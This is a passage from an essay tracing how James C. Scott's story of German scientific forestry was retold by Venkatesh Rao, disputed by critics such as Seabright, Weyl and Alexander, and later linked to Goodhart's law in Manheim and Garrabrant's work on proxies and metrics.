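Later historians support Scott most firmly on what happened to the peasants. Grewe explains that farmers used woodland as extra farmland, and that in many regions grazing, fodder and leaf fertiliser mattered almost more to them than felling trees. From the late eighteenth century, forestry authorities increasingly shut them out, and many lawsuits followed. Families who could not afford fodder, fertiliser or coal often had to take what they needed, which the new rules made a crime.

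The harm began before the spruce plantations, though. German rulers had issued hundreds of woodland regulations in the sixteenth century, and in some territories fines for breaking such rules later brought in more money than wood sales did. Newcomers also lost out under the older system, because villagers with rights in a wood tried to keep them from getting any. The conflict eased from the middle of the nineteenth century, as people left for the cities and America and as coal and artificial fertiliser became available. These changes helped foresters enforce rules they had struggled to enforce before.

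Scott is less reliable on why it happened. Grewe's evidence supports Guha's objection that states often tried to stop people's uses of the forest rather than simply ignoring them. Foresters dismissively called these uses *Nebennutzungen*, or peripheral uses. Conifers were attractive partly because they ended much of the grazing. Foresters also had a practical argument for stands of identical trees, which was that overcutting would show immediately, whereas it could go unnoticed for decades in a mixed wood full of animals and people. If Grewe is right, the peasants lost their woods mainly because officials wanted the land for something else, and a more detailed survey of how the villagers used it would not have prevented this.

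## What did Venkatesh Rao's 2010 essay change?

Rao left out most of this history when he introduced Scott's book to readers of his blog, Ribbonfarm, on 26 July 2010. He thought the book too difficult to review or summarise, so he briefly explained its main idea instead. He gave the forest five sentences and a pair of pictures, and centred the essay on a seven-step recipe for failure. Later bloggers copied the recipe, sometimes without mentioning the forest.

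### The forest in five sentences

According to Rao, the German state was "only interested" in maximising tax revenue from forestry, so it measured acreage, yield and market value and ignored everything else. Its surveyors could not make sense of the wild woods. Foresters gradually turned them into orderly stands of the highest-yielding trees, and the catastrophes that followed "were inevitable".

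Rao kept Scott's points that the state wanted revenue and found the forest unreadable, but he stated both more strongly. Scott admitted to exaggerating slightly about revenue, and the money he described came from timber in the crown's own forests, not from taxes. Rao called the woods "wild and unruly", whereas Scott said felling had badly degraded many of them.

Rao left out the wood shortage, so his officials' only problem is their own difficulty in reading the forest. He also left out the profitable first rotation and the century or so before the damage showed, so failure seems to follow directly from the plan. He omitted the peasants too, and he gave no figures, so a reader can't tell how bad the "catastrophes" were.

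The word "inevitable" is Rao's. Scott called monocultures more fragile "as a rule" and the simplified forest "more vulnerable", which doesn't mean that every plantation must fail. Rao explains a few paragraphs later that imposing simplicity on a rich reality makes it "brittle". Brittleness is a reason to expect trouble eventually, but a brittle system can last a long time if nothing disrupts it.

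Any short version has to leave things out, but Rao could have mentioned that the forestry succeeded for nearly a century. Scott did so in one sentence, calling it a "resounding success", when he shortened the story himself less than two months later. His version was an essay for the Cato Institute's online magazine, which appears in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, and in it he acknowledged, "In abbreviating, of course, I simplify as well." Like Rao, he omitted the wood shortage and the percentage. He also called the long-run consequences "catastrophic" and repeated his mistake about *Waldsterben*.

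The pictures, which Rao used with Scott's permission, are also slightly misleading. Rao presents them as an illustration of scientific forestry in Germany, but in *Seeing Like a State* Scott captions one as a partly managed, partly regrown forest and the other as a poplar plantation in Tuscany. Neither caption mentions Germany or spruce. Rao needed a visual contrast because he insists that legibility is "not a metaphor" and refers to what people can see. This suits forests and farmland better than surnames, which he also mentions, because giving villagers surnames doesn't change how their village looks.

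### The recipe and Scott's four conditions

In Rao's recipe, a planner looks at a complicated thing, such as the social life of an old city, and fails to understand how it works. The planner decides that the city is irrational instead of admitting this failure. The planner then imagines how the city ought to look if it were built from scratch, and argues that this vision is rational because it is simple and orderly. Finally, the planner uses authoritarian power to impose the vision, demolishing the old city if necessary, and the plan fails horribly.

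Scott's four conditions for a full-scale disaster describe a whole society, including its records, ideology, government and power to resist, while Rao describes a mistake in reasoning. Rao keeps authoritarian power as one of the steps but leaves out the society too weak to resist. This changes the remedy. Scott thought ambitious planners could do some good where they had to negotiate with organised citizens, so he had reason to care about who could stop them. Rao told a commenter on 1 August 2010 that better thinking could reduce this kind of failure.

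Rao also thinks the danger of simplification starts earlier than Scott does. Scott considers maps and registers dangerous only in combination with other things, while Rao blames the desire for legibility itself, which tempts people to mistake their own confusion for disorder in what they are looking at.

Rao stays closer to Scott when he explains why the plans fail. He argues that a planner with a single purpose sees everything that serves other purposes as clutter and removes it. The clearing of dead wood from the spruce plantations is a good example, although Rao does not mention it.

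The rest of the recipe fits the forest badly. Scott's officials complained that they could not predict what the old woods would earn, which is reasonable for someone preparing a budget, and did not think the woods irrational. They did not understand the soil, but Scott says that people still do not entirely understand the processes involved. Villagers knew a great deal about the mixed woods, but they had never grown two generations of pure spruce. The plan also did roughly what its designers wanted for about eighty years. The recipe fits an old city better, because residents can often say what the planner has missed, and Rao thought that urban planning showed the pattern most clearly.

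In the same reply, Rao distinguished failure through misunderstanding from failure through malice, in which officials understand the situation well enough and govern it for their own benefit. He said his essay was about misunderstanding. If officials deliberately shut villagers out to make room for timber, as some historians think, the recipe does not explain the peasants' losses.

### From governments to private life

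Rao adds a psychological explanation to Scott's account. He suspects that people are drawn to legibility because it calms the anxiety they feel when something looks chaotic. His evidence is an anecdote from Steven Johnson's popular book *Mind Wide Open*. Johnson, who was having his brain scanned, suggested starting with a picture of random noise because it would be meaningless. The researcher explained that brains "go crazy" looking for order in noise, so scans usually begin with something like a checkerboard.

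Rao calls the idea a conjecture, and one anecdote about patterns on a screen gives it little support. The officials Scott describes already had plainer motives, because a uniform forest was easier to supervise and its timber easier to sell. The conjecture more plausibly explains the later fussiness about neat forests.

In an aside for technical readers, Rao tries to describe the order that the planner misses. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. The digits of π look random, but a short program can generate any number of them. Rao thinks complex realities are similar, with a hidden order beneath their apparent noise. A commenter called Kay asked why a planner's simple formula shouldn't approximate reality well if a fairly simple rule lies underneath it. Rao's comparison does seem to support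 the planner's case. An old forest may be hard to manage because it has no short description, in which case it is not much like π.

Rao's psychological explanation was easy to extend beyond governments. He writes that companies and individuals show "exactly the same pattern", and that these cases interest him most. Scott had already included large commercial firms, so Rao's addition is the individual. His example is a person who cannot examine their own life deeply, applies a crude twelve-step formula to it, and fails. Rao's own recipe calls for authoritarian power, but such a person commands no state and can give up the formula at any time, so this case is at best an analogy.

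Rao also applied the idea to history. He thought there was a strong case that the Roman Empire fell through a failure of this kind, though he was still reading Gibbon and had not made up his mind. He did not know whether British officials had made a flexible Indian caste system rigid by trying to document and govern it, as some argued, but if they had, he thought Scott's model would describe it "perfectly". For programmers, he compared high-modernist planning to the urge to throw away old software and start again.

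This breadth helps explain the essay's appeal but is also a weakness. A model that applies equally to Rome, a software project and somebody's New Year's resolutions needs a way to identify the cases it does not fit. Scott had tied high modernism to a particular period and particular professions. He also warned in *Seeing Like a State* that anyone who has made a new pair of lenses will be tempted "to look at everything through the same spectacles".

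### Time zones and the metric system

Rao recognized that some of these schemes had worked. Besides standard time, he discusses the metric system, which spread in the Napoleonic era. He thought it was often stupid compared with the local measures it replaced, each of which was adapted to its own use. He also thought it took power from local people and created injustices. But it made communication easier and helped long-distance trade.

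Rao then considers the objection that the recipe merely replaces arrangements that work well locally with one that works well overall. He answers that the reformers never weigh the gains against the losses. They impose one view as best for everyone, believe that science supports them, and do not notice that the change leaves anyone worse off.

This argument is better than the recipe, but different from it. A reformer can decide carefully or carelessly and still get a good result by luck. If time zones came from the same process as failed cities, "fail horribly" cannot be a fixed final step, and Rao says that the process does not always end in "unmitigated disaster". The forest might even belong with the metric system among the lucky results, since the state and its timber buyers gained for at least one rotation, though villagers lost a great deal. Rao had left out the first crop, so his readers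 could not see this possibility.

### Who read it

The comments under the essay contain some of the earliest evidence of its readers. Rao had suggested that the Byzantine Empire was less legible than Rome and arguably lasted longer. On 19 August 2011, someone signing as gwern, the name of a prolific LessWrong contributor, replied that the empire was a mixture. Its tax system was highly legible, because officials fixed the total in advance and divided it among regions, cities and villages, but its diplomacy depended on secret deals and abandoned allies. So at least one person from the rationalist community was probably using Rao's vocabulary more than five years before Alexander's review, without mentioning the forestry example.

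In November 2010, a commenter called Nico already saw "strong parallels" with AI. Nico complained that researchers kept trying to build intelligent systems that people could easily understand, and thought messy solutions found by evolutionary search worked better. The comment is about how people design AI, not about measures or wrong objectives.

Rao had described planned cities such as Brasília as unliveable, but in September 2011 Marcio Baraco, who had lived in Brasília for more than ten years, called it rather pleasant. He said visitors think nobody walks because they look for pedestrians beside the cars, while residents cross the grass five metres away. He suspected that Scott had imposed an abstract reading on a place he did not recognise.

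Elsewhere, the essay introduced readers to Scott's book. In 2013 the foldl.me blogger discovered Rao's blog through Ben Kuhn, a blogger in the effective altruism movement, and put the book on a reading list immediately after finishing the essay (*Sunday links 5*). In *RhizoRhetoric and Legibility* (2014), a blogger interested in academic writing, who found the essay through a reader's comment, called Scott "James C. Stewart". Rao gives the name correctly, so the mistake is the blogger's own, and it suggests that the blogger did not have the book to hand.

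For some readers, the essay could replace the book. In *Notes on the Legibility War*, David MacIver (2019), a software developer, put Scott first on a reading list but added that "really you can just read" Rao's essay or one of MacIver's own. He also warned that making something simple enough to control may remove complexity that keeps it healthy, which is the moral of the forest story, though he didn't mention forests.

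Rao's recipe was also repeated without the forestry example. A blog post of 27 November 2013, titled *Legibility*, reproduces the opening of his essay, including all seven steps, but stops just before the forest paragraph. The LessWrong notes from 2020, also titled *Legibility*, copy the steps but never mention forestry.

The meaning of legibility shifted as others took up the term. Rao and his guest writers on Ribbonfarm soon applied it to time and to people's status within a group. In *Consensual Hells* (akkartik.name, 2014), Kartik Agaram used it to discuss how organisations can resist capture by insiders, and proposed limiting individual discretion at the top and encouraging it at the edges. Scott had used the word for a quality that a village or a forest could have more or less of, but LSE's *The illogic of legibility* (2021), a post on how governments think, defines it as the "very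 human tendency" to simplify complex systems in order to control them. The post then gives Rao's recipe as the explanation.

In *Legibility as a relationship*, MacIver (2020) writes that he had come to use the concept "wrong", although he preferred his version. He defines illegibility as the amount of work a particular person or institution must do to understand something. One village's weights and measures are no harder to understand than another's, but they become a problem for a government that has to deal with hundreds of villages. Because the government is powerful, the villages have to adapt to it. MacIver argues that marginalised people similarly have to make themselves understandable to everyone else.

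MacIver was closer to Scott than he thought, because legibility in Scott's work already depends on who is looking. In his essay for Cato Unbound, Scott describes a road in Connecticut that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Both names work for the people who live there, but they would be useless to an ambulance dispatcher who knows of several Durham Roads. MacIver did depart from Scott by applying the idea to individuals judging one another, as well as to states judging their subjects, and Rao had opened the way to that.

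A copying error helps to distinguish Rao's readers from Scott's. Scott wrote that the premodern state was "partially blind", but Rao misquoted this as "particularly blind", and the 2013 repost repeats the mistake. Recto (2025), who works in technology and had read the book itself, quotes the phrase correctly in his review, *Seeing Like a State by James C. Scott*. He attributes the book's popularity among technologists partly to Alexander and does not mention Rao. Another reason he gives is that software depends on legible societies, because a database with columns for first and family names is useful only where people have both.

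Scott's ideas were reaching other online readers at the same time. A round-up of blog posts about *Seeing Like a State*, published on 17 September 2010, quotes the political scientist Henry Farrell and the economist Tyler Cowen arguing over whether markets, like states, destroy local knowledge. It does not mention Rao, whose essay was less than two months old.

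## Does the story show that planning from above fails?

Readers of Scott's book have argued since 1999 about whether it shows that planning from above generally fails, or only that some plans failed. Alexander raised doubts about Scott's choice of cases at the end of his 2017 review on Slate Star Codex and returned to the question in 2021 in a public argument with the economist Glen Weyl.

### What Scott said he was claiming

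The subtitle of *Seeing Like a State* is *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, and Scott does mean only certain schemes. He criticizes planning that leaves no room for local knowledge, and writes in his introduction that he is "emphatically not making a blanket case" against bureaucratic planning or even against high modernism. He also denies admiring everything local and traditional, since practical knowledge often goes together with domination and exclusion. Where a state is not both utopian and authoritarian, he says, people have to weigh the benefits of each intervention against its harms. In the third chapter, *Authoritarian High Modernism*, he adds that utopian aspirations "per se are not dangerous", but go wrong when the rulers who hold them have no commitment to democracy or civil rights.

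Scott goes further elsewhere in the same introduction, writing that authoritarian schemes "inevitably fail" when they exclude local knowledge. He also calls Soviet collectivisation "extreme but diagnostic", which invites readers to see milder plans as having the same faults to a lesser degree. Biggs (2002), in *James C. Scott. Seeing Like a State*, read the book as a classic of "structural dysfunctionalism". On this reading, the experts' diagnosis is the problem, so failure will continue as long as experts are in charge.

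Scott also cut a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American regional development programme begun in the 1930s, because the book was too long. The chapter would have let readers compare collectivisation with a high-modernist scheme under an elected government.

### The missing successes

The economist Bradford DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, asked why Scott began in Germany when he could have begun in England. A century or so earlier, people there had experimented systematically with crop rotation and soil nutrients, and had learned how to get high yields that would last. DeLong's answer was that Scott thought the German foresters typical of how twentieth-century states behaved. But one example cannot show what is typical. The English example is also limited, because it shows that systematic knowledge can succeed but does not clearly show that a state can.

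DeLong agreed with most of the book, but thought that the economist Friedrich Hayek had made its main argument decades earlier. Hayek held that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, who cannot pass it up a hierarchy in a usable form. His argument gives a reason to expect trouble from any plan that needs knowledge its planners can't collect, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of cases. It gives less reason to worry about plans that need little of that knowledge. A vaccination campaign, for example, requires much less knowledge about each village than a collective farm does.

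In *The Aestheticising Vice* (London Review of Books, 1999), the economist Paul Seabright complained that people are biased against stories in which planning works. His example is a wealthy couple with no experience of making wine who bought a vineyard in the Languedoc, in southern France, in the early 1970s. Two professors told them that they could match the great wines of Bordeaux by following the science closely. They followed the advice, and a French guide compared their first declared vintage, from 1978, to Château Lafite. Seabright says that nobody who hears him begin this story expects it to end well. Neither one vineyard nor one forest shows how often planning works. But if people prefer stories in which experts fail, they will retell stories like the forest and forget stories like the vineyard, however common each outcome is.

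Seabright also thought that Scott used "fail" in two senses. One is that a plan disappoints its keenest supporters, which is trivially true of every ambitious plan. The other, much stronger, is that people would have been better off without the plan. Seabright says Scott never quite asserts the stronger claim, but hints at it by listing modern scientific agriculture alongside Soviet collectivisation as if their failures were comparable. He found Scott "infuriatingly" coy about the forest in particular, because Scott doesn't say whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry.

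In a May 2017 review, also titled *Seeing Like a State*, the blogger Peter McCluskey much preferred the book's discussion of legibility to its chapters on high modernism. He thought Scott was fairly balanced about legibility, which made taxes fairer and helped officials track diseases, but also disrupted local arrangements that worked and helped the Nazis find Jews. The forest example belongs to this discussion, though McCluskey doesn't mention it. He found the high modernism chapters repetitive and one-sided. He didn't want 250 pages of evidence that Soviet-style planning was destructive, because he thought this was painfully obvious by 1998.

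McCluskey's most useful point comes from comparing the book's account of Tanzania with one by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Fukuyama agreed that forcing people into villages was a disaster, but gave it one paragraph. He left the impression that making the country more legible had done good overall, mainly because a common language helped people cooperate. McCluskey considered neither account balanced. The same country can look like a failure or a modest success, depending on which policies an author describes. McCluskey advised reading Alexander's review instead of the book.

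In The Roots of Progress' *Two mini-reviews*, Jason Crawford objected to Scott's four conditions for disaster. He compared them to saying that the worst wildfires need overgrown brush, a long dry season, strong winds and a committed arsonist, and he thought the book should have been first and foremost a critique of authoritarianism. This is a fair point about blame, and Scott partly makes it himself when he says that the mixture becomes potentially lethal only once an authoritarian state is involved. But authoritarianism doesn't explain why the plans failed, since a dictator can impose a good plan as well as a bad one. Crawford also attributes to Scott the belief that "all order is false", which is hard to reconcile with Scott's description of maps and registers in the book as vital to welfare and freedom.

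### The Green Revolution

Crawford's counterexample, which Sustrik also uses in his 2026 review, is the Green Revolution. In the middle of the twentieth century, the agronomist Norman Borlaug and others bred high-yielding crops, and farmers who grew them with synthetic fertiliser harvested far more grain. Sustrik calls this top-down, science-driven and generic, much like the schemes in Scott's book, and says it saved millions from starvation. He compares the famine deaths of collectivisation with the eight billion people now alive, most of whom eat the products of scientific agriculture. That comparison gives agriculture too much credit, since those people also depend on medicine, trade and much else. But the Green Revolution still shows that a standard solution from a distant research station can work across continents.

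It is harder to say whether the Green Revolution was planning from above. One reader told Sustrik that the governments of Mexico and India had resisted the new crops rather than imposed them. Even where officials promoted the seed, a farmer could in principle sow one field with it and compare the harvests, whereas a Soviet peasant could not test collectivisation that way. The Green Revolution is therefore strong evidence against the idea that outside experts have nothing to teach farmers, but weaker evidence about plans that people cannot refuse.

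Sustrik adds that people who live by metis often want to escape it. He describes a family whose plot is a careful mix of crops. They know their land well, but if two crops fail the children go hungry, and the parents hope that the children will get government jobs. Scott writes mostly about officials who want predictability, and Sustrik points out that their subjects may want it too. He thinks that a Prussian plantation, however ugly, was more predictable than a natural forest. It probably was for the first rotation, but storms and beetles made later crops less predictable.

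### Weyl against the technocrats

Weyl drew a much broader lesson from Scott than any of these critics would accept. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) defined technocracy as the view that experts trained in formal methods should make most policy, leaving the public to judge the results. He thought Scott's book was perhaps "the definitive treatment" of technocracy's dangers. He was partly criticising his own work in mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for auctions, votes and similar systems, and he considered much of his book *Radical Markets* technocratic.

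His argument doesn't use the forest. He says that experts have to simplify and tend to come from a narrow social group, so every formal system leaves out something important that its designers cannot see. People outside the group may see it, but they can't express it through votes, clicks or prices, which are often the only responses the system accepts. If the public may judge only the final result, no one corrects the plan until a disaster happens.

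Weyl's historical cases are the famine in Soviet Ukraine, modernist city planning, postwar economic management and the rapid privatisation of Eastern Europe. He adds recent ones, including the 2008 financial crisis and American auctions of radio spectrum. The recent cases partly answer Crawford, because they show experts missing things in countries with free elections, but they also partly support him, because none did nearly as much harm as the famine.

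Weyl then criticized the rationalist community, effective altruism and work on AI alignment. He thought effective altruists tended to dismiss ideas not put in rationalist terms. He saw alignment researchers as wanting to specify what is good in the formal language of a small group. If that language will always miss something essential, the problem cannot be solved as they have posed it. He compared their approach to asking how to make a brilliant dictator serve the public, when a democrat would ask how to avoid having a dictator. He wanted AI systems whose goals and likely failures ordinary people could understand, and institutions that would stop any small group, human or artificial, from holding too much power.

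### Alexander's reply and what followed

Alexander (2021), in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, complained that everyone analyses the same three failures: Soviet collective farms, Brasília and the New York planner Robert Moses. He described other cases in the language that critics use for Brasília: experts with mathematical models forced vaccines on a hostile population, despite rallies against smallpox vaccination that drew tens of thousands of people in nineteenth-century England; nine unelected judges overturned the school systems of thousands of communities to end racial segregation; and the American government spent $114 billion on a grid of interstate highways. He also included coronavirus lockdowns, and climate change, where he thought the United States had gone wrong by not following the experts. He asked whether Scott had proved that such schemes never work, or had collected "man-bites-dog"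 cases that are interesting because they are rare.

These examples refute the claim that planning from above always fails. They are weaker evidence against Scott, who expected planners to do better where citizens could resist, as citizens did in these cases. Alexander mentions hundreds of "freeway revolts", and says that where the government could not crush them, it moved the roads to areas with less political influence. This makes the highways harder to count as a simple success, because the country gained a road network while the people least able to object bore the harm, much as German states gained timber while villagers lost their grazing.

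Alexander also argued that "technocracy" combines several separate questions: whether plans come from above or arrangements grow up from below, whether a fixed rule or somebody's judgement decides, how democratic the government is, whether it follows experts or popular opinion, and whether it consults the people affected. He thought fixed rules often protected people from the powerful. A simple formula for drawing electoral districts, for example, leaves less room for cheating than a committee of politicians does. He also noted that Weyl wanted experts' plans to be "legible" to the public, whereas Scott worried about officials who wanted to make the public legible to themselves.

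Alexander said the famous failures were not technocratic by Weyl's own definition. Moses had no training in planning, nobody had chosen the Soviet leaders on merit, and Oscar Niemeyer, the architect of Brasília, had not built a planned village and an ordinary one to see which worked better. Alexander conceded that such a test might still have misled Niemeyer. A trial of the spruce could have misled foresters in the same way, since it would have shown an excellent crop even after a full eighty-year rotation. Weyl had made a related point in 2019, warning that most experiments are short and so rely on whatever people can measure quickly.

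Alexander defended effective altruism at length. He pointed out that Weyl had listed biological catastrophe among the movement's far-fetched concerns only a few months before the coronavirus pandemic. He said it would be kinder to skip Weyl's section on AI, so he didn't answer its argument about alignment.

In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, a response that Alexander published on his blog, Weyl admitted that his grasp of rationalist views was limited, but pointed out that several of his examples were recent and unfamiliar. He also disputed two of Alexander's examples of success. He argued that technocrats did not invent desegregation, since activists had campaigned for it for decades. He thought Taiwan had handled the coronavirus best, and gave some of the credit to its digital minister, Audrey Tang, who had set out to do things differently. He said he objected to formal mechanisms only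 when people adopted them without explaining them to those who think in other ways.

Alexander conceded that he had been unfair about the examples but held his position on desegregation, arguing that activists had also spent decades campaigning for Soviet communism. He read Scott as contrasting a government plan, however good, with people living their lives without one. On that reading, a lockdown is planning from above even if officials consult everyone first. Weyl was mainly comparing good and bad ways for experts to govern, so the two men were often answering different questions.

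Opinion on LessWrong varied. *Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy and the Rationalist* rated Weyl's essay "pretty good" for an outsider's critique, while *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat* argued that he was a technocrat himself, citing a pandemic plan he had helped write at Harvard. In *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism*, published in October, Weyl (2021) withdrew his hostility and regretted singling out a community he had confused with Silicon Valley as a whole. He still found many of his criticisms reasonable, and called the new essay "more a confession and warning than an apology".

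### What a collection of failures can show

Cases chosen because they failed can show how a plan goes wrong. In December 1928, three Americans in a Chicago hotel room spent two weeks planning an enormous Soviet wheat farm, settling its layout, machinery, workforce and crop rotations in advance. The farm, near Rostov-on-Don, grew a lot of wheat in its early years but was a complete economic failure. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott attributes this mostly to local conditions that the plan ignored, such as the soil, weather, roads, politics and workers' skills. One case like this, if a historian follows it closely enough, can establish that plans do fail in this way.

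The story can't show how often the mechanism ruins a plan. Suppose that governments had tried 1,000 large schemes. An author could write the same book about six disasters whether 100 of the schemes had failed that badly or 900 had, so readers couldn't work out the failure rate from the six cases.

Failures alone can test Scott's claim that a full-scale disaster requires all four of his conditions, since a single disaster without one of them would prove him wrong. But passing this test may not mean much, because nearly all modern governments keep maps and registers, so historians will find them behind successes as well as disasters. To learn whether high modernism makes disaster more likely, someone would also have to study high-modernist schemes that turned out well.

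A fair sample would start from a list of schemes compiled without regard to how they ended, perhaps from old budgets or legislation, because histories give more space to spectacular failures. The researcher would have to define planning from above beforehand, or it would be too easy to explain successes away. Weyl comes close to doing this when he calls the great successes of technocracy exceptions that prove the rule. The researcher would also have to compare each scheme with what would probably have happened without it, because unplanned arrangements can fail too. For example, gradual overuse had damaged many of the woods that the foresters replaced. Even then, the forest would be hard to classify, because the answer would depend on which rotation the researcher looked at and whether the villagers' losses counted.

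The answer might also differ by field. *On Scott contra Weyl*, a blog post about Scott Alexander's exchange with Weyl, accepts leaving physics and medicine to technocrats, but not areas where people can't easily tell an expert from a crackpot. A failure rate also wouldn't be enough to decide policy, because one famine can do more harm than many successful roads do good.

Some readers think the story can be useful without any of this. A LessWrong commenter responding to Seabright suggested treating the popular version of Scott's book as a "directional corrective", a push away from planning that ignores local knowledge. Whether people need that push depends on their existing habits. Alexander believed that most people who try to improve the world already rely on intuition and could use a little more science, while Weyl had spent his career among people with the opposite habit.

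## How did the story become attached to Goodhart's law?

Rao did not mention Goodhart's law in his 2010 essay, and neither did Alexander when he told the forest story at the start of his review. In *Two Cheers for Anarchism* (2012), James C. Scott retold the forest story and later discussed Goodhart's law by name, but he did not connect the two in either passage. In 2016 Manheim connected the law to Rao's idea of legibility, but did not mention the forest story.

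### Scott's 2012 book

In this version Scott defined the foresters' target more precisely than he had in 1998, as the most cubic metres of timber per hectare. He then described Henry Ford's attempt to grow rubber for car tyres in the Brazilian Amazon. Rubber trees there naturally grow far apart among other species, so their pests cannot easily build up. Ford planted them in rows, and they succumbed to disease within a few years. Rubber monocultures did fairly well in Southeast Asia, because the Dutch and British had moved the trees there without most of their natural enemies. Scott presented the forest and Ford's plantation as cases of planners meeting a "recalcitrant nature" that they poorly understood.

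Scott's examples of Goodhart's law all involve people. He reuses the French tax on doors and windows, which he described in 1998 without naming the law, and adds several modern cases. Universities judge scholars by how often others cite them, and Scott had heard of "rings" of scholars who agreed to cite one another. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. The figures affected promotions and leave, so the people counting treated nearly every body as an enemy soldier. Eventually the total exceeded the known strength of the enemy forces.

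Scott may have kept the two discussions apart because householders, scholars and soldiers had reasons to change the numbers, while spruce trees did not. He comes nearest to joining the ideas in a passage on city planning, where he lists people who pursue one objective and neglect the rest. Farmers want the most bushels of corn per acre, carmakers want the most cars for their money, and foresters turned the forest into "a one-commodity machine". He objects there that the objective is too narrow, not that a measure has stopped being accurate.

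### Manheim's replacement for the recipe

In his Ribbonfarm post of 9 June 2016, Manheim starts with why people measure things. Measurement helps when their intuition is unreliable, when they do not trust each other, or when a system is too complicated to understand directly. He thinks the world has generally improved wherever metrics have spread, but he sees trouble when people use a simple measure to manage a complicated system, which he relates to "imposed legibility". He replaces Rao's recipe for failure with three elements: metrics leave out dimensions of the system, they ignore causes, and people mistake them for goals. He does not mention Scott's 2012 book.

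A dimension here is one of the numbers needed to describe something. Suppose three people divide a supply of bread and cloth. Describing the result takes four numbers, two for each of the first two people, because the third gets whatever is left. With *n* people and *g* goods, it takes (*n* − 1) × *g* numbers. Each person may also value the result differently. Economists often combine these values into one figure for social welfare and look for the division that makes it highest. Manheim, half joking, says that this figure represents something but that it is hard to tell what. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Manheim cites it for the broader claim that no correct figure exists.

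To explain causes, Manheim borrows a diagram by the statistician Cosma Shalizi of what affects students' grades in two consecutive statistics courses. Grades in the earlier course predict grades in the later one, partly because both depend on what students have learned. Someone can make that prediction without knowing why it works, but raising the later grades requires knowing what causes them, because only a change to those causes, such as better teaching or a lighter workload, will help.

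Manheim calls the last element reification, or treating an abstraction as a real thing. He compares it to an optical illusion in which people see a triangle that nobody has drawn. A bond rating, for example, is useful to investors only as an estimate of the risk that the borrower will not repay. But once regulators use ratings to decide how much capital a bank must hold, the rating itself matters. Scott gave a similar example in 2012 of firms that studied the rating agencies' formulas and designed very risky bonds to earn top ratings. Both men were writing after the 2008 financial crisis, so the resemblance is not evidence that Manheim had read Scott's book.

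These elements replace more of Rao's recipe than Manheim acknowledges. Rao's planner dismisses the existing system and replaces it by force, but Manheim's manager may respect the system and leave it in place. The manager rewards people according to a number, and they change the system in pursuit of the reward. Manheim's account makes failure a risk of ordinary management, even for managers who are neither arrogant nor especially powerful, and drops Scott's concern with people who are too weak to resist.

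Manheim moved further from the high-modernist planner in a follow-up published on Ribbonfarm that September, *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals*. It opens with Alice telling the Cheshire Cat that she does not much care where she goes. Manheim thinks most organisations have only a rough idea of what they want, and that this vagueness can be harmless or even useful. Scott's planners, by contrast, knew exactly what they wanted but were wrong about what it required.

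The June post also makes a stronger claim than its examples can support. Manheim writes that nobody can get a metric exactly right, so the system will always drift away from the real goal. But he also believes that metrics do more good than harm, which implies that many imperfect metrics are worth using. The damage a metric does presumably depends on how badly it fits the goal and how hard people optimize for it.

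Manheim doesn't use the forest as an example, and none of the eleven comments under his post mentions it. It would have been easy to add, since a figure for timber leaves out grazing and firewood, and the foresters who relied on it did not understand why the first crop had grown so well. Manheim's last examples are about software. He blames Facebook's pursuit of user engagement for the spread of sensational stories, and says that a system meant to reduce reoffending became racially biased because its metric did not include fairness. Legibility, Goodhart's law and algorithms had thus appeared together on Rao's blog in 2016, nine months before Alexander reviewed Scott's book.

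### From LessWrong to the 2018 paper

Manheim's own account suggests that AI researchers interested him in Goodhart's law and that he then brought it to Rao's circle. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) thanks Garrabrant and Abram Demski, another researcher on AI alignment, for "prompting my initial interest in Goodhart's Law", and Rao for letting him explore the ideas in guest posts. He was already writing about the law in June 2016, so if he remembers correctly, the AI researchers had prompted him before then.

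Manheim also credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant worked, with prompting his research on metrics for groups of interacting AI systems. He says this research led to much of his thinking about how the same problems affect human organisations. People concerned with AI were one source of his ideas about management, as well as an audience for them.

In a LessWrong post of 30 December 2017, Garrabrant distinguished four ways a proxy can fail. His running example is basketball. Tall people tend to be better at the game, but the tallest person in the world will probably not be the best player. He does not mention Scott, Rao or forests. Manheim replied in a comment, linking to his own 2016 post and saying that he ought to formalise his ideas in a similar way. He also thought that only one of the four, in which somebody else exploits the proxy for their own ends, might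 have been what Goodhart meant.

That comment is the clearest connection between Garrabrant's taxonomy and Scott's ideas. A reader could follow its link to Manheim's post, and from there to what is almost certainly Rao's essay, which includes the forestry story. But the comment came after Garrabrant's post, so it does not show that he took anything from Rao or Scott.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe their 2018 paper as an expansion of Garrabrant's earlier post, and hope it will be useful in economic regulation, public policy, machine learning and AI alignment. They think the subject is especially important for AI, because the harm from a bad proxy depends on how much power goes into optimising it, and AI can supply a great deal. Their seven references include the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and works by Goodhart and the social scientist Donald Campbell, who described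 a similar law. They don't cite Scott, Rao or Manheim's own posts on Ribbonfarm, and they don't discuss forests or legibility.

Manheim and Garrabrant kept some of Manheim's earlier ideas. Their paper has a category for failures of cause and effect, and they reuse his example of grades that rise without any more learning. They add the example of someone who chooses a site for windmills by measuring the wind there, then builds so many that they slow the wind and make the measurements useless. Nobody is cheating in this example, which makes it more like the forest than most of the others.

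The paper's example of government folly is the cobra story, in which British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for every dead cobra, so people began breeding cobras to kill. Manheim and Garrabrant twice express doubt that this happened, but they use the story because it is familiar and makes the mechanism clear. Nobody in the forest story grew bad spruce to collect a reward, so it would not have illustrated the same mechanism, and it would have needed more explanation.

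Manheim's 2020 paper does not cite Scott either, although one of its points fits the forest well. Manheim warns that when the results people care about arrive too late to measure, they have to rely on earlier results whose connection to the goal may be unknown. His example is schools, which want pupils to have satisfying lives but have to judge their progress by grades. A forester with an eighty-year rotation faces the same difficulty. But much of Manheim's practical advice, such as using secret metrics, checking at random and deciding some details afterwards, would not have helped the forester, because it works by making it harder for people to cheat.

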